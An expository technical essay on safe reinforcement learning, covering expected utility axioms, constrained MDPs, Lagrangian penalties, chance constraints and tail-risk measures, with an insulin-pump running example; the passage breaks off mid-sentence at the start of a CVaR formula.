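Expected utility theory explains why a reward always trades harm off against benefit. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in 1947. They proved that a person acts as if maximising the average of some number exactly when the person's preferences between lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) obey four axioms. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues add a fifth axiom about timing and prove that a Markovian reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent a set of preferences if and only if all five hold. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) advises designers to learn what these axioms require, since writing down a reward means accepting them.

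The continuity axiom matters most for safety. Suppose someone likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C. Continuity requires some probability p at which the person is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

For the pump, let A be a day of good glucose control worth 100 points, B a day of slightly high glucose worth 98, and C a day like A but with a severe episode. Continuity requires that some risk of a severe episode exactly offset the improvement from B to A, and the penalty for an episode determines that risk. With a penalty of 2,000, for example, a risk of 1 in 1,000 offsets the two-point improvement.

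An engineer who gives safety absolute priority recognises no such exchange. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, formalise this view with an outcome so bad that any positive chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. The conflict with continuity follows in two steps:

1. If the lottery between A and C carries no risk of C, it is simply A, which is better than B.
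2. If it carries any risk of C, however small, it is worse than B.

It jumps from better to worse without ever being equal to B, so no finite reward can represent the preference.

Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that if preferences obey all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms except continuity, a list of numbers can represent them. Two lists are compared like words in a dictionary, by the first entry that differs. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a single infinitely bad outcome requires only two numbers. The first depends on the probability of safety, and the second, which only breaks ties, depends on the expected return.

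This result can count against rewards or against absolute priority. People who take insulin accept some risk of severe hypoglycaemia in exchange for better long-term health. Absolute priority would forbid this if a safer treatment existed, however poor its results. Like a very large penalty, it would also give up much of the patient's glucose control for a tiny reduction in risk. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that their approach suits only objectives that people cannot trade off, and that such cases may be less common in practice. Many engineers want something in between, a small tolerance for harm that stays fixed however much benefit is on offer.

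### Constrained Markov decision processes

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) offers such a tolerance. It adds a cost to the ordinary model, separate from the reward, and asks for the policy that solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r_t] subject to E[Σ γ_cᵗ c_t] ≤ d.

Here r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t, γ and γ_c are their discount factors, and d is the limit on expected total cost. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference for the theory.

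If the states and actions are finite, the transition probabilities are known and the two discount factors are equal and below 1, a linear programme solves the problem exactly. Its unknowns are state-action frequencies. The frequency x(s, a) is the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The expected return is then Σ r(s, a)x(s, a), and the expected cost is Σ c(s, a)x(s, a). The frequencies cannot be negative, and for every state s′ they must satisfy

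Σ_a x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a),

where μ(s′) is the probability that a run starts in s′ and P gives the transition probabilities. This equation balances the accounts: visits to a state equal starts there plus arrivals from elsewhere. The programme maximises the return subject to this equation and the cost limit. Dividing x(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability with which the policy should choose a.

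The best policy often has to be random, as in the coin toss, but it may not need much randomness. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (first published in 2005), Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) report an earlier proof that with one limit, equal discount factors and a fixed starting state, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, and only between two actions.

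Even so, the result may trouble a doctor, because the patient's condition on a given morning does not affect whether the patient gets the riskier treatment. The result also violates independence, another axiom of expected utility theory, which requires a person who prefers A to B to keep that preference when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third option C. The engineer prefers the cautious policy to the brisk one because the brisk one breaks the limit. Mixing each policy half and half with the cautious one leaves the cautious policy unchanged but turns the brisk policy into the coin toss. The engineer's preference then reverses, because the engineer ranks the coin toss above the cautious policy.

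Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal and also show that a CMDP can violate continuity. The coin-toss policy uses up the whole allowance for harm, so mixing in even slightly more of the brisk policy exceeds the limit and makes the mixture rank below the cautious policy. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute some problems with CMDPs to the loss of independence. The optimal policy may need to randomise, and there may be no single policy, fixed over time, that is best from every starting state. Strict priority violates only continuity and has neither problem.

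A limit on average harm isn't irrational just because it violates the independence axiom. The limit applies to the whole policy, so the risk allowed in one decision depends on how much of the allowance the others use. But the engineer should expect the optimal policy to use the entire allowance wherever doing so earns the most reward.

### Letting the algorithm adjust the penalty

When the transition probabilities are unknown, many algorithms use a Lagrange multiplier, written λ. Let R(π) be the expected return of policy π and C(π) its expected cost. The algorithm looks for the policy that maximises

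R(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant and does not affect which policy is best. As Wachi and colleagues point out, when reward and cost have the same discount factor, the rest is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each unit of cost changes the reward by a fixed amount. The multiplier is therefore a penalty, but the algorithm adjusts it during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d))

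Ĉ is the measured average cost and η is a step size. The multiplier rises when Ĉ is above the limit and falls when it is below.

With a limit of 1 day in 2,000, the right multiplier for the pump is 2,000, the penalty at which the brisk and cautious policies tie. The multiplier is the return gained per unit of additional permitted risk. Raising the permitted risk by 1 in 10,000 would let the pump use the brisk policy on another tenth of days and gain 0.2 points, and 0.2 divided by 0.0001 is 2,000.

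This removes a major difficulty with fixed penalties, because the engineer no longer has to know the threshold beforehand. But the algorithm still has to observe harm before it can react. Suppose it updates λ after every 100 days of data from the brisk policy. About 90% of these batches contain no episode, so λ falls even though the policy breaks the limit. A batch with one episode shows a rate of 1%, 20 times the limit, and λ jumps. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) cites earlier work on an algorithm of this type whose training became less robust when violations were infrequent.

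At each update, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, searches a small region around the current policy for an improvement that should also satisfy the limit. Eckel and colleagues describe CPO as the first general-purpose method of this kind with theoretical guarantees. In their survey, Wachi and colleagues credit it with no guarantee of safety during training or after convergence, but credit several later algorithms with one or both. The two descriptions are compatible because CPO's theory bounds how far an idealised update can exceed the limit, and the practical algorithm only approximates that update. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark of simulated robots in which penalty methods outperformed CPO. Other researchers have tried CMDP algorithms on simulated patients with diabetes.

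### When the correct penalty gives an unsafe policy

Massiani and colleagues use a small example to show that even the correct penalty may not lead to a safe policy. A controller in a safe state can stay there and earn nothing, or take an action that earns 1 point and leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1 and the limit on discounted risk is 0.01. The controller chooses only θ, the probability of taking the failing action.

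The calculation discounts both the point and the failure by one step, so the expected return and the discounted risk are both 0.1θ. The limit requires 0.1θ ≤ 0.01, so the best permitted policy takes the failing action with probability θ = 0.1.

Now replace the limit with a penalty p. The controller pays it one step after the failure, so it is discounted twice, and the penalised return is

0.1θ − 0.01θp = 0.1θ(1 − 0.1p).

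If p is below 10, the best policy always fails. If p is above 10, the best policy never fails, but it gives up return that the limit allows. If p is exactly 10, the penalised return is zero for every θ, so the correct policy ties with every other policy, including one that always fails and one that never does. Raising the limit to 0.05 would change the correct θ to 0.5 but leave the correct penalty at 10.

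This is consistent with strong duality, which holds for CMDPs. Strong duality means that for some multiplier λ, the penalised and constrained problems have the same optimal value (once the constant λd is included) and share at least one optimal policy. Other optimal policies of the penalised problem may still exceed the limit. Massiani and colleagues conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks in which the designer accepts some risk.

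The pump has the same problem. At λ = 2,000, the brisk policy, the cautious policy and the coin toss all score 98 after the penalty. A learner that always finds the best policy for the current λ would switch to the brisk policy whenever λ fell slightly below 2,000, and to the cautious policy whenever it rose above. The average harm over training might meet the limit even if the final policy did not.

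This is a fault in the solution method, not the limit. The linear programme finds the right policy because it includes the limit explicitly. An engineer can also measure a finished policy's average harm before using it. If the limit is zero, the difficulty disappears for the deterministic systems that the exact-penalty theorem covers, because the task becomes an ordinary MDP confined to the viability kernel.

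### Different runs with the same average

A policy can meet a limit on average harm and still produce runs in which every step is unsafe. Suppose that each run lasts 1,000 steps. One policy has 25 unsafe steps in every run. Another has none in 97.5% of runs and 1,000 in the remaining 2.5%. Both average 25 unsafe steps per run, so either both policies meet a given limit on that average or both violate it.

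For the pump, such a run lasts about three and a half days. Under the first policy, every patient has low glucose for about two hours. Under the second, one patient in 40 has low glucose for the whole run, and the others never do.

Markov's inequality gives the most that an average can tell us about such extremes. For a total cost C that is never negative and any level a above zero,

P(C ≥ a) ≤ E[C] / a.

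Every run that costs at least a adds at least a to the total, so if a fraction q of runs cost that much, the average is at least qa. With an average of 25, at most 2.5% of runs can cost 1,000 or more, and at most 25% can cost 100 or more. The second policy reaches the 2.5% bound exactly, so no tighter bound is possible without further information. For levels of 25 or below, the bound is 100% or more and rules nothing out.

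An engineer can also use the inequality in reverse, by choosing an acceptable probability and then finding a limit on expected cost that guarantees it. Keeping the expected cost below 0.1 is enough to ensure that at most 1 run in 1,000 has 100 or more unsafe steps. But this limit is so strict that it rules out a policy with exactly one unsafe step in every run, whose expected cost of 1 is ten times the limit.

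An average also doesn't reflect how harm clusters in time. Eckel and colleagues criticise average cost for treating rare severe harm and frequent mild harm as equal, and illustrate the timing problem with two runs of a simulated agent near a forbidden zone. The runs have similar total costs, but the longest unbroken stretch inside the zone is 8 steps in one and 3 in the other. The researchers argue that a long violation does more harm than a few brief ones and also gives the learner less information about where the boundary lies.

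Eckel and colleagues propose a measure that divides the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps in each run by the length of the run. They then average the largest value from each batch of runs. This measure suits low blood glucose better than a car crash, which may take only one step. It serves only to compare algorithms during training and does not limit what they do.

Their experiments suggest that meeting even an ordinary average limit can be hard. They tested five algorithms, including CPO, on a simple navigation task with runs of up to 50 steps and a cost limit of 5. The best permitted position lay in a corridor that the agent could reach by crossing the forbidden zone or going round it. On the second of four difficulty levels, only one algorithm settled in the corridor without breaking the limit, and none did on the two hardest levels.

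### A probability is also an average

Most of these criticisms concern costs that accumulate with every unsafe step. An engineer can instead choose a cost for which a limit on the average is also a limit on the probability of harm.

Geibel and Wysotzki motivate this choice with a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure rises too high. The return measures the plant's yield, and they consider it inappropriate to include an explosion in the same number when lives are at stake. They therefore define a set of error states, which end the run, and record a cost of 1 if the run reaches one of them and 0 if it does not. If the probability of reaching an error state is ρ, then the expected total cost is

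1 × ρ + 0 × (1 − ρ) = ρ.

The average cost is the probability of harm, so a limit of 0.0005 means that harm occurs in at most 1 run in 2,000. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) later built on the same definition of risk.

Much now depends on how harm is defined. If harm means any unsafe step, the policy with 25 unsafe steps in every run has a risk of 100%, while the policy with 1,000 unsafe steps in a few runs has a risk of only 2.5%. If harm means at least 100 unsafe steps in one run, the first policy's risk falls to 0 and the second's is still 2.5%. To apply the second definition, the controller must track a running count of unsafe steps in its state.

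The average cost also equals the probability of harm only if harm is counted at most once per run. A pump keeps working after a severe episode, so its state must record whether one has already happened. Without this record, the average cost counts every unsafe step. Wachi and colleagues show that the expected number of unsafe steps is never smaller than the probability of at least one, so limiting the expected number also limits the probability, but the limit may be stricter than necessary. If each episode lasts an hour, or 12 steps, and a patient has at most one a day, a limit of 0.001 expected unsafe steps a day keeps the daily probability of an episode to at most 1 in 12,000.

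Discounting the cost has the opposite effect, making the limit too loose. In Massiani and colleagues' example, the limit on discounted risk was 0.01, yet the best permitted policy failed with probability 0.1. The error can still be large with a more usual discount factor. For the pump at γ = 0.99, a limit of 1 in 1,000 on discounted cost would permit a true risk of about 1 in 235 if the harm came twelve hours later.

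If the reward is discounted but the cost is not, their weighted sum is no longer a standard return. Geibel and Wysotzki warn that their learning algorithm may then oscillate instead of converging. They suggest training it on the discounted risk while checking the undiscounted risk against the limit.

It also matters whose risk is averaged. Wachi and colleagues' basic formula averages over all starting states, so a policy could meet a limit of 1 in 2,000 even if it was certain to harm one patient in 2,000 and harmless to everyone else. Geibel and Wysotzki apply the limit separately to each starting state of interest, which rules out such a policy. The stricter rule makes the problem harder, since there may be no single fixed, deterministic policy that is best from all those states.

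Their algorithm gives each policy the score ξV − ρ, where V is its expected return and ρ its risk. It starts with ξ = 0, so it first minimizes risk alone, which shows whether any policy can meet the limit. It then raises ξ in steps until the risk from some starting state exceeds the limit. In one test, an agent moved around a grid with error states along two edges, and each move went in an unintended direction with probability 0.21. The limit on risk was 0.13. The policy with the highest return exceeded this limit when the agent started from either of two squares, while the algorithm found a policy that met it from every square outside the error states.

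The algorithm considers only deterministic policies, so it can miss the best solution. For the pump, it would choose the cautious policy, which scores 98 points, and miss the coin toss, which scores 99, though some patients might prefer the cautious policy.

The grid also shows why aversion to variance in returns is a poor substitute for a limit on harm. Geibel and Wysotzki found that a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goal as fast as possible. Because a policy can be consistently bad, an aversion to variance would not necessarily steer the agent away from danger, even if a reward could express it.

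A penalty and a limit can both use the average of the same 0-or-1 cost, so averaging is not the basic problem. But only a penalty lets enough benefit outweigh the harm. If the engineer gives ten times as many points for good glucose control, the brisk policy's advantage rises from 2 points to 20, and the penalty needed to offset it rises from 2,000 to 20,000. The table compares three rules the engineer might have set before this change.

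| Rule | Result when the brisk policy gains 2 points | Result when it gains 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 3,000 per episode | Cautious policy, no episodes | Brisk policy, episodes on 1 day in 1,000 |
| Limit of 1 day in 2,000 | Coin toss, episodes on 1 day in 2,000 | Coin toss, episodes on 1 day in 2,000 |
| Absolute priority for safety | Cautious policy, no episodes | Cautious policy, no episodes |

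Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with an agent looking for the shortest path past an unsafe region. Under a penalty, the agent cuts through part of the region to save distance. Under absolute priority, it goes around the whole region. Under a limit, it may do either, depending on how much risk the limit permits.

A 0-or-1 cost ignores severity. An episode counts as 1 whether the patient recovers after a relative gives them a glass of juice or falls into a coma. If the engineer limits only the probability of an episode, a policy that makes episodes rarer but more often fatal can still meet the limit.

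## What does a limit on the probability of harm guarantee?

A 0-or-1 cost lets an engineer limit the probability of harm, but the engineer still has to decide what counts as harm. When harm builds up over a run, as minutes of low blood glucose do, a natural choice is a chance constraint on the total cost. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, use a form equivalent to

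P(Σ γᵗ c_t > d) ≤ δ.

Here c_t is the cost at step t, d is the largest acceptable total, and δ is the permitted probability of exceeding it. Suppose a run is one day, γ is 1, and the cost counts minutes below 54 mg/dL. With d = 25 and δ = 1%, at most one day in 100 may include more than 25 such minutes. Unlike a limit on the average, this limit does not let days with few such minutes offset days with too many.

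### A limit for each step or for the whole run

An engineer can apply a chance constraint to each step separately or to the whole run. A patient usually cares about the whole-run version, called a joint chance constraint, because small risks at 288 steps can add up to a large daily risk. Separate limits are easier to compute with, as *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) explains, so engineers often replace one joint limit with many separate ones.

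The union bound, also known as Boole's inequality, justifies the replacement:

P(harm at any step) ≤ P(harm at step 1) + … + P(harm at step N).

The inequality holds because the right-hand side counts every harmful run at least once. To keep the daily risk below 1 in 1,000, a pump can keep the risk at each of its 288 steps below 1 in 288,000. The limits for each step need not be equal. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) requires only that they add up to no more than the total limit, so an engineer could allow more risk after meals and less overnight.

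If the steps are independent and the risks small, the bound is only slightly higher than the true risk. With 288 steps that each carry a risk of 1 in 288,000, the true daily risk is 0.09995%, and the bound is 0.1%. The bound overstates the risk mainly when unsafe steps cluster because, like a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps, it counts an hour-long episode 12 times.

The bound can even be lower for the more dangerous policy. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) describes two policies for a three-step task. One becomes unsafe at the first step with probability 0.1, and the other at the last step with probability 0.2. The first policy's failures last for all three steps, so its bound is 0.3, while the second policy's bound is only 0.2 even though it fails twice as often.

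The same paper measured the loss on a simulated vehicle that had to stay out of an unsafe area with probability at least 60%. The best policy found with the union bound had an average cost of 5,822, while an exact method achieved 4,122. The gap shrinks as the required probability approaches 100%, provided the system can reach that level.

An exact method counts only the first violation in each run, so the probabilities for each step add up to exactly the probability of harm. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) applies this sum to runs that never end. It shows that a system can have a positive probability of staying safe forever, even if disturbances can be of any size, as long as the chance of a first violation falls fast enough over time. That can happen when disturbances fade, but a pump's disturbances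 don't fade because the patient keeps eating, so a limit per day or per year is more realistic.

### Why probabilities are harder to limit than averages

A linear programme can solve a constrained MDP because the average cost depends only on how often the policy takes each action in each state. But the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a limit also depends on which actions occur together in that run.

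Suppose that a pump can give a risky dose at breakfast and another at dinner. Each risky dose costs 1, and the day's total must not exceed 1. There are several ways to give a risky dose at half of all breakfasts and half of all dinners:

- If the pump tosses a separate coin for each meal, it exceeds the limit on a quarter of days.
- If one toss settles both meals, it exceeds the limit on half of days.
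- If one toss decides which of the two meals gets the risky dose, it never exceeds the limit.

The average cost is 1 and the state-action frequencies are the same in every case, so a calculation based on them cannot distinguish these policies.

The example also shows that the set of permitted policies is generally not convex, meaning that a blend of two permitted policies may not be permitted. Suppose one policy always gives the risky dose at breakfast and never at dinner, and another does the reverse. Each gives exactly one risky dose a day, so neither ever exceeds the limit. But averaging their action probabilities at each meal produces the policy with separate coin tosses, which exceeds the limit on 25% of days. With δ = 10%, this blend is not permitted, although both original policies are. An algorithm that adjusts action probabilities gradually can therefore pass through forbidden policies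 on the way from one permitted policy to another.

Choosing one of the two policies at the start of each run and following it throughout avoids this problem, because the mixture's risk is then the average of the two policies' risks. Schmid and colleagues prove that a mixture of at most two deterministic policies can be optimal when the goal is to stay in a safe set for a fixed number of steps. Each policy needs a record of whether the run has already left the safe set.

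### Recording the remaining budget

For a limit on total cost, the controller has to track how much of the budget is left, which a yes-or-no memory can't record. Adding this remaining budget, b, to the ordinary state gives an augmented state. The value of b starts at d and falls by the cost of each step. If it drops below zero, the run has violated the limit.

The violation probability can then be calculated backwards from the end of the run. Let q_t(s, b) be the probability that the run ends over budget, given state s and remaining budget b at step t. At the end, q is 1 if b is negative and 0 otherwise. At every earlier step,

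q_t(s, b) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) q_{t+1}(s′, b − c),

where a is the action that the policy chooses, c is the cost of the step, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This is a Bellman recursion, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, in which each value is an average of values one step later.

Suppose a day has three meals. At each meal the pump can give a brisk dose, which causes a mild low with probability 0.1, or a cautious dose, which never causes one. The budget allows one low a day. If every dose is brisk, the probabilities of ending the day over budget are as follows.

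| Before | One low still allowed | None still allowed | Already over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Lunch | 0.01 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Breakfast | 0.028 | | |

Before dinner with no lows left, only a low at dinner can break the limit, so the probability of breaking it is 0.1. Before lunch, the probability is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 with no lows left and 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 with one low left. The probability for the whole day is therefore 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.028.

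If the limit is 1%, this policy is too risky. A pump that doesn't track the budget can give brisk doses at only two fixed meals, for a risk of 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. A pump that tracks the budget can give brisk doses at breakfast and lunch, and a third at dinner if there has been no low so far. Its risk is also 1%, but it gives an average of 2.81 brisk doses a day instead of 2. The memory therefore not only makes the calculation possible but also lets the pump give more brisk doses at the same risk.

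### Certifying a policy from limited data

The recursion requires the transition probabilities, which a learner has to estimate. Lu and Yi handle the estimation error with an upper bound on the violation probability, which they call a Bellman distributional certificate.

Their algorithm draws the same number of sample transitions for every state and action. Around the observed frequencies for each pair, it forms a set C(s, a) of transition probabilities that are consistent with the data. It then runs the recursion pessimistically, using the member of the set that makes a violation most likely:

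q̄_t(s, b) = max over p in C(s, a) of Σ p(s′) q̄_{t+1}(s′, b − c).

The engineer chooses a high probability with which every set contains the true probabilities. When every set does, the true risk is no higher than the certificate. The algorithm rounds the starting budget down and each cost up, and reserves part of the budget for costs beyond the last step it examines. It may therefore reject a safe policy, but rounding cannot make it accept an unsafe one.

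Suppose the data show only that the risk of a low after a brisk dose is between 5% and 15%. The pessimistic recursion uses 15% throughout, so the policy with 2.81 brisk doses has a certified risk of 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% and fails the 1% limit. Its true risk is exactly 1%, but no finite amount of data would bring the upper estimate down to exactly 1%.

Lu and Yi therefore compare their algorithm with the best policy with a safety margin m, meaning that its risk is at most δ − m under the rounded calculation. If the limit in the example were 1.5%, the margin would be half a percentage point, and the policy would pass once the data had reduced the upper estimate for a single dose from 15% to about 12.2%. If no policy passes, the algorithm returns none and reports the problem as unresolved.

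The guarantee from one set of samples covers every policy in the class, including one that the algorithm selects after seeing the data. This matters because an algorithm that searches many policies for the one that looks safest tends to pick one that, by chance, looks safer in the sample than it is. Testing each policy separately would require correcting for the number of policies tested, which can grow exponentially with the number of states.

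For S states and A actions, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the number of sample transitions needed to come within ε of the comparison policy's return is proportional to

S · A · [ 1 / ((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1 / ((1 − γ)m²) ],

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term is the data needed to estimate returns, and the second is the data needed to certify safety. Lu and Yi also prove a lower bound of the same form. In the worst case, no algorithm that learns deterministic policies from such samples can do substantially better.

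The second term can dominate when the permitted risk is small, because the margin must be smaller than that risk. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.5 and a limit of 1 in 1,000, a margin of half the limit makes the second term 400 million per state and action, compared with 4 million for the first. These figures are what the theorem requires, leaving out constants and logarithms. The lower bound does not show that a limit this strict needs this much data, because the hard cases in its proof permit violations in more than a fifth of runs.

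The theorem also rests on several assumptions:

- The learner has a generative model, a simulator that can start from any state and try any action. A real patient cannot provide this.
- Each state and action leads to at most a known, fixed number of next states. Glucose varies continuously, so an engineer would have to divide it into a few coarse levels first.
- A planning oracle, a solver whose speed the theorem ignores, finds the best certified policy.

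The oracle may need a lot of computing time, which the bounds don't include because they cover only the amount of data. Lu and Yi prove that finding the best deterministic policy exactly is NP-hard, even when the transitions are known and involve no chance. No known method solves every large case of an NP-hard problem quickly. The proof converts the knapsack problem into a chance-constrained one. At each step the controller takes or leaves an item. The item's value becomes reward, its weight becomes cost, and the knapsack's capacity becomes the budget.

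Lu and Yi tested the algorithm on a simulated power grid with 14 connection points and one battery. The limit allowed at most a 15% probability that the total severity of line overloads would exceed 0.3. With 5,000 samples per state and action, the algorithm found the best permitted policy in all 60 trials. The competing method used Markov's inequality to enforce the limit, by keeping the average cost below 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045. It returned no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer, and even with perfect knowledge of the grid its return would have been slightly lower, 4.455 instead of 4.464. That difference is only about 0.2%, so the test is better evidence that the algorithm needs less data than that it achieves a higher return. The test also did not cover rare harm, because the limit allowed a probability as high as 15%.

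The same paper offers a second algorithm for problems where estimating every transition is impractical. It learns a policy from complete runs, tests the policy on new runs, and accepts it only if an upper confidence bound on the violation probability is within the limit. The test protects against accepting an unsafe policy, but the algorithm does not guarantee that the policy will pass or that its return will be close to the best possible.

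### Limits based on the mean and the spread

Robot controllers often use neural networks and continuous states, which make tables of violation probabilities impractical. An early method for these problems, from *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022), limits a quantile called the value at risk, the lowest level that a run's cost exceeds with probability at most δ. Keeping the value at risk no higher than d is equivalent to keeping the probability that a run's cost exceeds d no higher than δ. In the paper's simulated navigation tasks, a method that kept the average cost near a limit of 15 still exceeded 15 in about 35% of runs, while the quantile method kept the rate close to its targets of 10% and 20%. The theory assumes deterministic transitions, and the method estimates extreme costs by fitting a standard curve to them.

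*Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simpler method, which sorts the results of simulated runs and reads the quantile from the sorted list. This makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but the estimate becomes unstable when violations are rare. If the true probability of a violation is p, the fraction of violations in N independent runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. For small p, the typical error is therefore about 1/√(pN) as a fraction of p. With 1,000 runs and p = 2%, the estimate is typically off by about a fifth. With p = 0.1%, the typical error is as large as p itself, and more than a third of batches contain no violation, so a learning algorithm gets no indication from them of which actions to change.

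Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid counting by using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the total cost. Cantelli's inequality limits how often any random quantity C can exceed its mean by a given amount x:

P(C − μ ≥ x) ≤ σ² / (σ² + x²), for x greater than 0.

The relevant amount here is the distance from the mean to the cost limit, so x = d − μ. Requiring the right-hand side to be at most δ, and rearranging, gives

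(1/δ − 1)σ² ≤ (d − μ)².

The mean must also be at most d. Any policy that meets both conditions satisfies the chance constraint, whatever the shape of its cost distribution.

Suppose the permitted probability is 1%, the cost limit is 25 and the mean cost is 5. Then 99σ² must be at most (25 − 5)² = 400, so the standard deviation σ can be at most about 2. If costs followed a bell curve, it could be as high as 8.6. The bound of 2 is stricter because it has to hold for any distribution with that mean and standard deviation. In the worst case, a run costs about 4.8 with probability 99% and 25 with probability 1%. The standard deviation is then also about 2, so raising the bound would require knowing more about how costs are distributed.

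Tangri and Calliess added the condition to CPO and called the result Canary. To estimate the variance step by step, Canary adds the cost accumulated so far to the state, much as the exact recursion adds the remaining budget. They tested it on three simulated tasks with a permitted violation probability of 2%, training 30 controllers for each task. The table gives the average violation probability and reward over the second half of training.

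| Task | No safety limit | CPO, counting violations | Canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot with a limited battery | 69.4%, reward 1,321 | 3.0%, reward 203 | 0.2%, reward 81 |
| Navigation around hazards | 51.2%, reward 69.0 | 6.0%, reward 12.1 | 1.1%, reward 4.0 |
| Grid with icy squares | 30.8%, reward 1.00 | 4.1%, reward 0.96 | 1.6%, reward 0.67 |

Canary's average was within the limit on every task, but 8 of the 90 individual controllers averaged more than 2%. Canary also earned much less reward, including about 60% less than CPO on the first task. Tangri and Calliess state that no update in their algorithm is guaranteed to produce a policy that satisfies the original constraint. Each update relies on approximations that are accurate only near the current policy, and sometimes no nearby policy meets the condition.

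In the walking and navigation tasks, every controller ended up violating the Cantelli condition. Most still met the 2% limit, because the inequality is so conservative that a policy can miss the condition by some margin and remain safe. This result is encouraging, but an engineer could not have relied on it beforehand. Assuming a bell curve would have been worse, because it would have underestimated the walking robot's violation probability by a factor of about two million.

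Canary's stability also depends on costs being nonzero in many runs, as battery use is. Its relative error depends on the number of runs with any cost, so it does not grow as the permitted probability shrinks. One assumption of the proof is that a few extreme runs do not dominate the estimates. Severe hypoglycaemia recorded as a 0-or-1 cost is nonzero in too few runs. Most 100-day batches from the brisk policy contain no episode, so the estimated mean and standard deviation are both zero, and the policy would pass the Cantelli test for any positive cost limit and any permitted probability above zero. Minutes spent with slightly low blood glucose might give earlier warning, but only if they are related to the severe episodes.

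### How bad, and who decides?

Like a 0-or-1 cost, a chance constraint on total cost ignores severity once a run is over the limit. With a limit of 25 minutes, a day with 26 minutes of low glucose counts the same as a day that ends in a coma.

Under this constraint, the best policy can also stop avoiding harm once a violation has occurred. In the three-meal example, suppose the patient has already had lows at breakfast and lunch. The day already counts as a violation, so a third low cannot raise the violation probability. If brisk doses earn more points, the best policy within the 1% limit gives another brisk dose at dinner, when the patient most needs caution.

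This happens in less artificial problems too. In 2023, Schmid and colleagues simulated a fishery that had to keep its stock above 13 units for 100 steps with probability at least 75%. Below that level, the stock almost never recovered. Once the risk of collapse was high, the best policy tried to catch all the remaining fish. It caught 130 units on average, compared with 122 for a method that penalised the controller for as long as the stock was too low. Schmid and colleagues call such policies "controversial" for many applications, because the controller may fail on purpose if that improves its average.

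Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, reduce the problem to a single choice between an action that costs nothing and always fails and an action that costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required probability of success is 25%, the lowest-cost policy picks each action with probability one half, so it chooses certain failure in half of all runs. The paper proposes leaving the cost of failed runs out of the objective. Always taking the second action is then as good as choosing at random, which removes the incentive to fail.

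The change suits cases such as an aircraft crash, after which fuel costs no longer matter. It suits a pump less well, because a patient still needs good treatment after a severe episode. It also gives the controller no incentive to limit the damage in failed runs, unless the engineer adds one.

The mathematics also doesn't determine the permitted probability. The experiments described here allowed violations in 2%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 40% of runs, figures the researchers chose to test algorithms. For an insulin pump, the manufacturer, the regulator, the doctor and the patient might each choose differently. A severe glucose low is more dangerous for a patient who lives alone than for one whose partner can help, so the patient who lives alone may accept worse glucose control to avoid it.

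## What do measures of tail risk add?

A chance constraint limits how often a run's cost exceeds a threshold, but not by how much. Measures of tail risk account for both. They come from finance, and *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) describes the most popular one, conditional value at risk (CVaR), as a gold standard in banking regulation.

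### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Let C be the total cost of a run and δ a small fraction, such as 5%. The value at risk (VaR) is the lowest level that C exceeds with probability at most δ. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction δ of runs. Many papers apply CVaR to returns instead, averaging over the lowest returns, so a higher CVaR is better.

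The table compares two invented pump policies by the minutes a patient spends below 54 mg/dL in a day.

| | Even policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of days | 0 minutes | 0 minutes |
| 6% of days | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 4% of days | 30 minutes | 180 minutes |
| VaR at 5% | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| CVaR at 5% | 28 minutes | 148 minutes |

Both policies have a VaR of 20 because only 4% of days exceed 20 minutes, while 10% exceed 0. The worst 5% of days are the 4% above 20 minutes and another 1% at 20 minutes. The average over these days is (4 × 30 + 1 × 20)/5 = 28 for the even policy and (4 × 180 + 1 × 20)/5 = 148 for the erratic policy. Both policies satisfy a chance constraint that allows more than 25 minutes on up to 5% of days.

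Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a way to find both measures at once. For costs, their formula is

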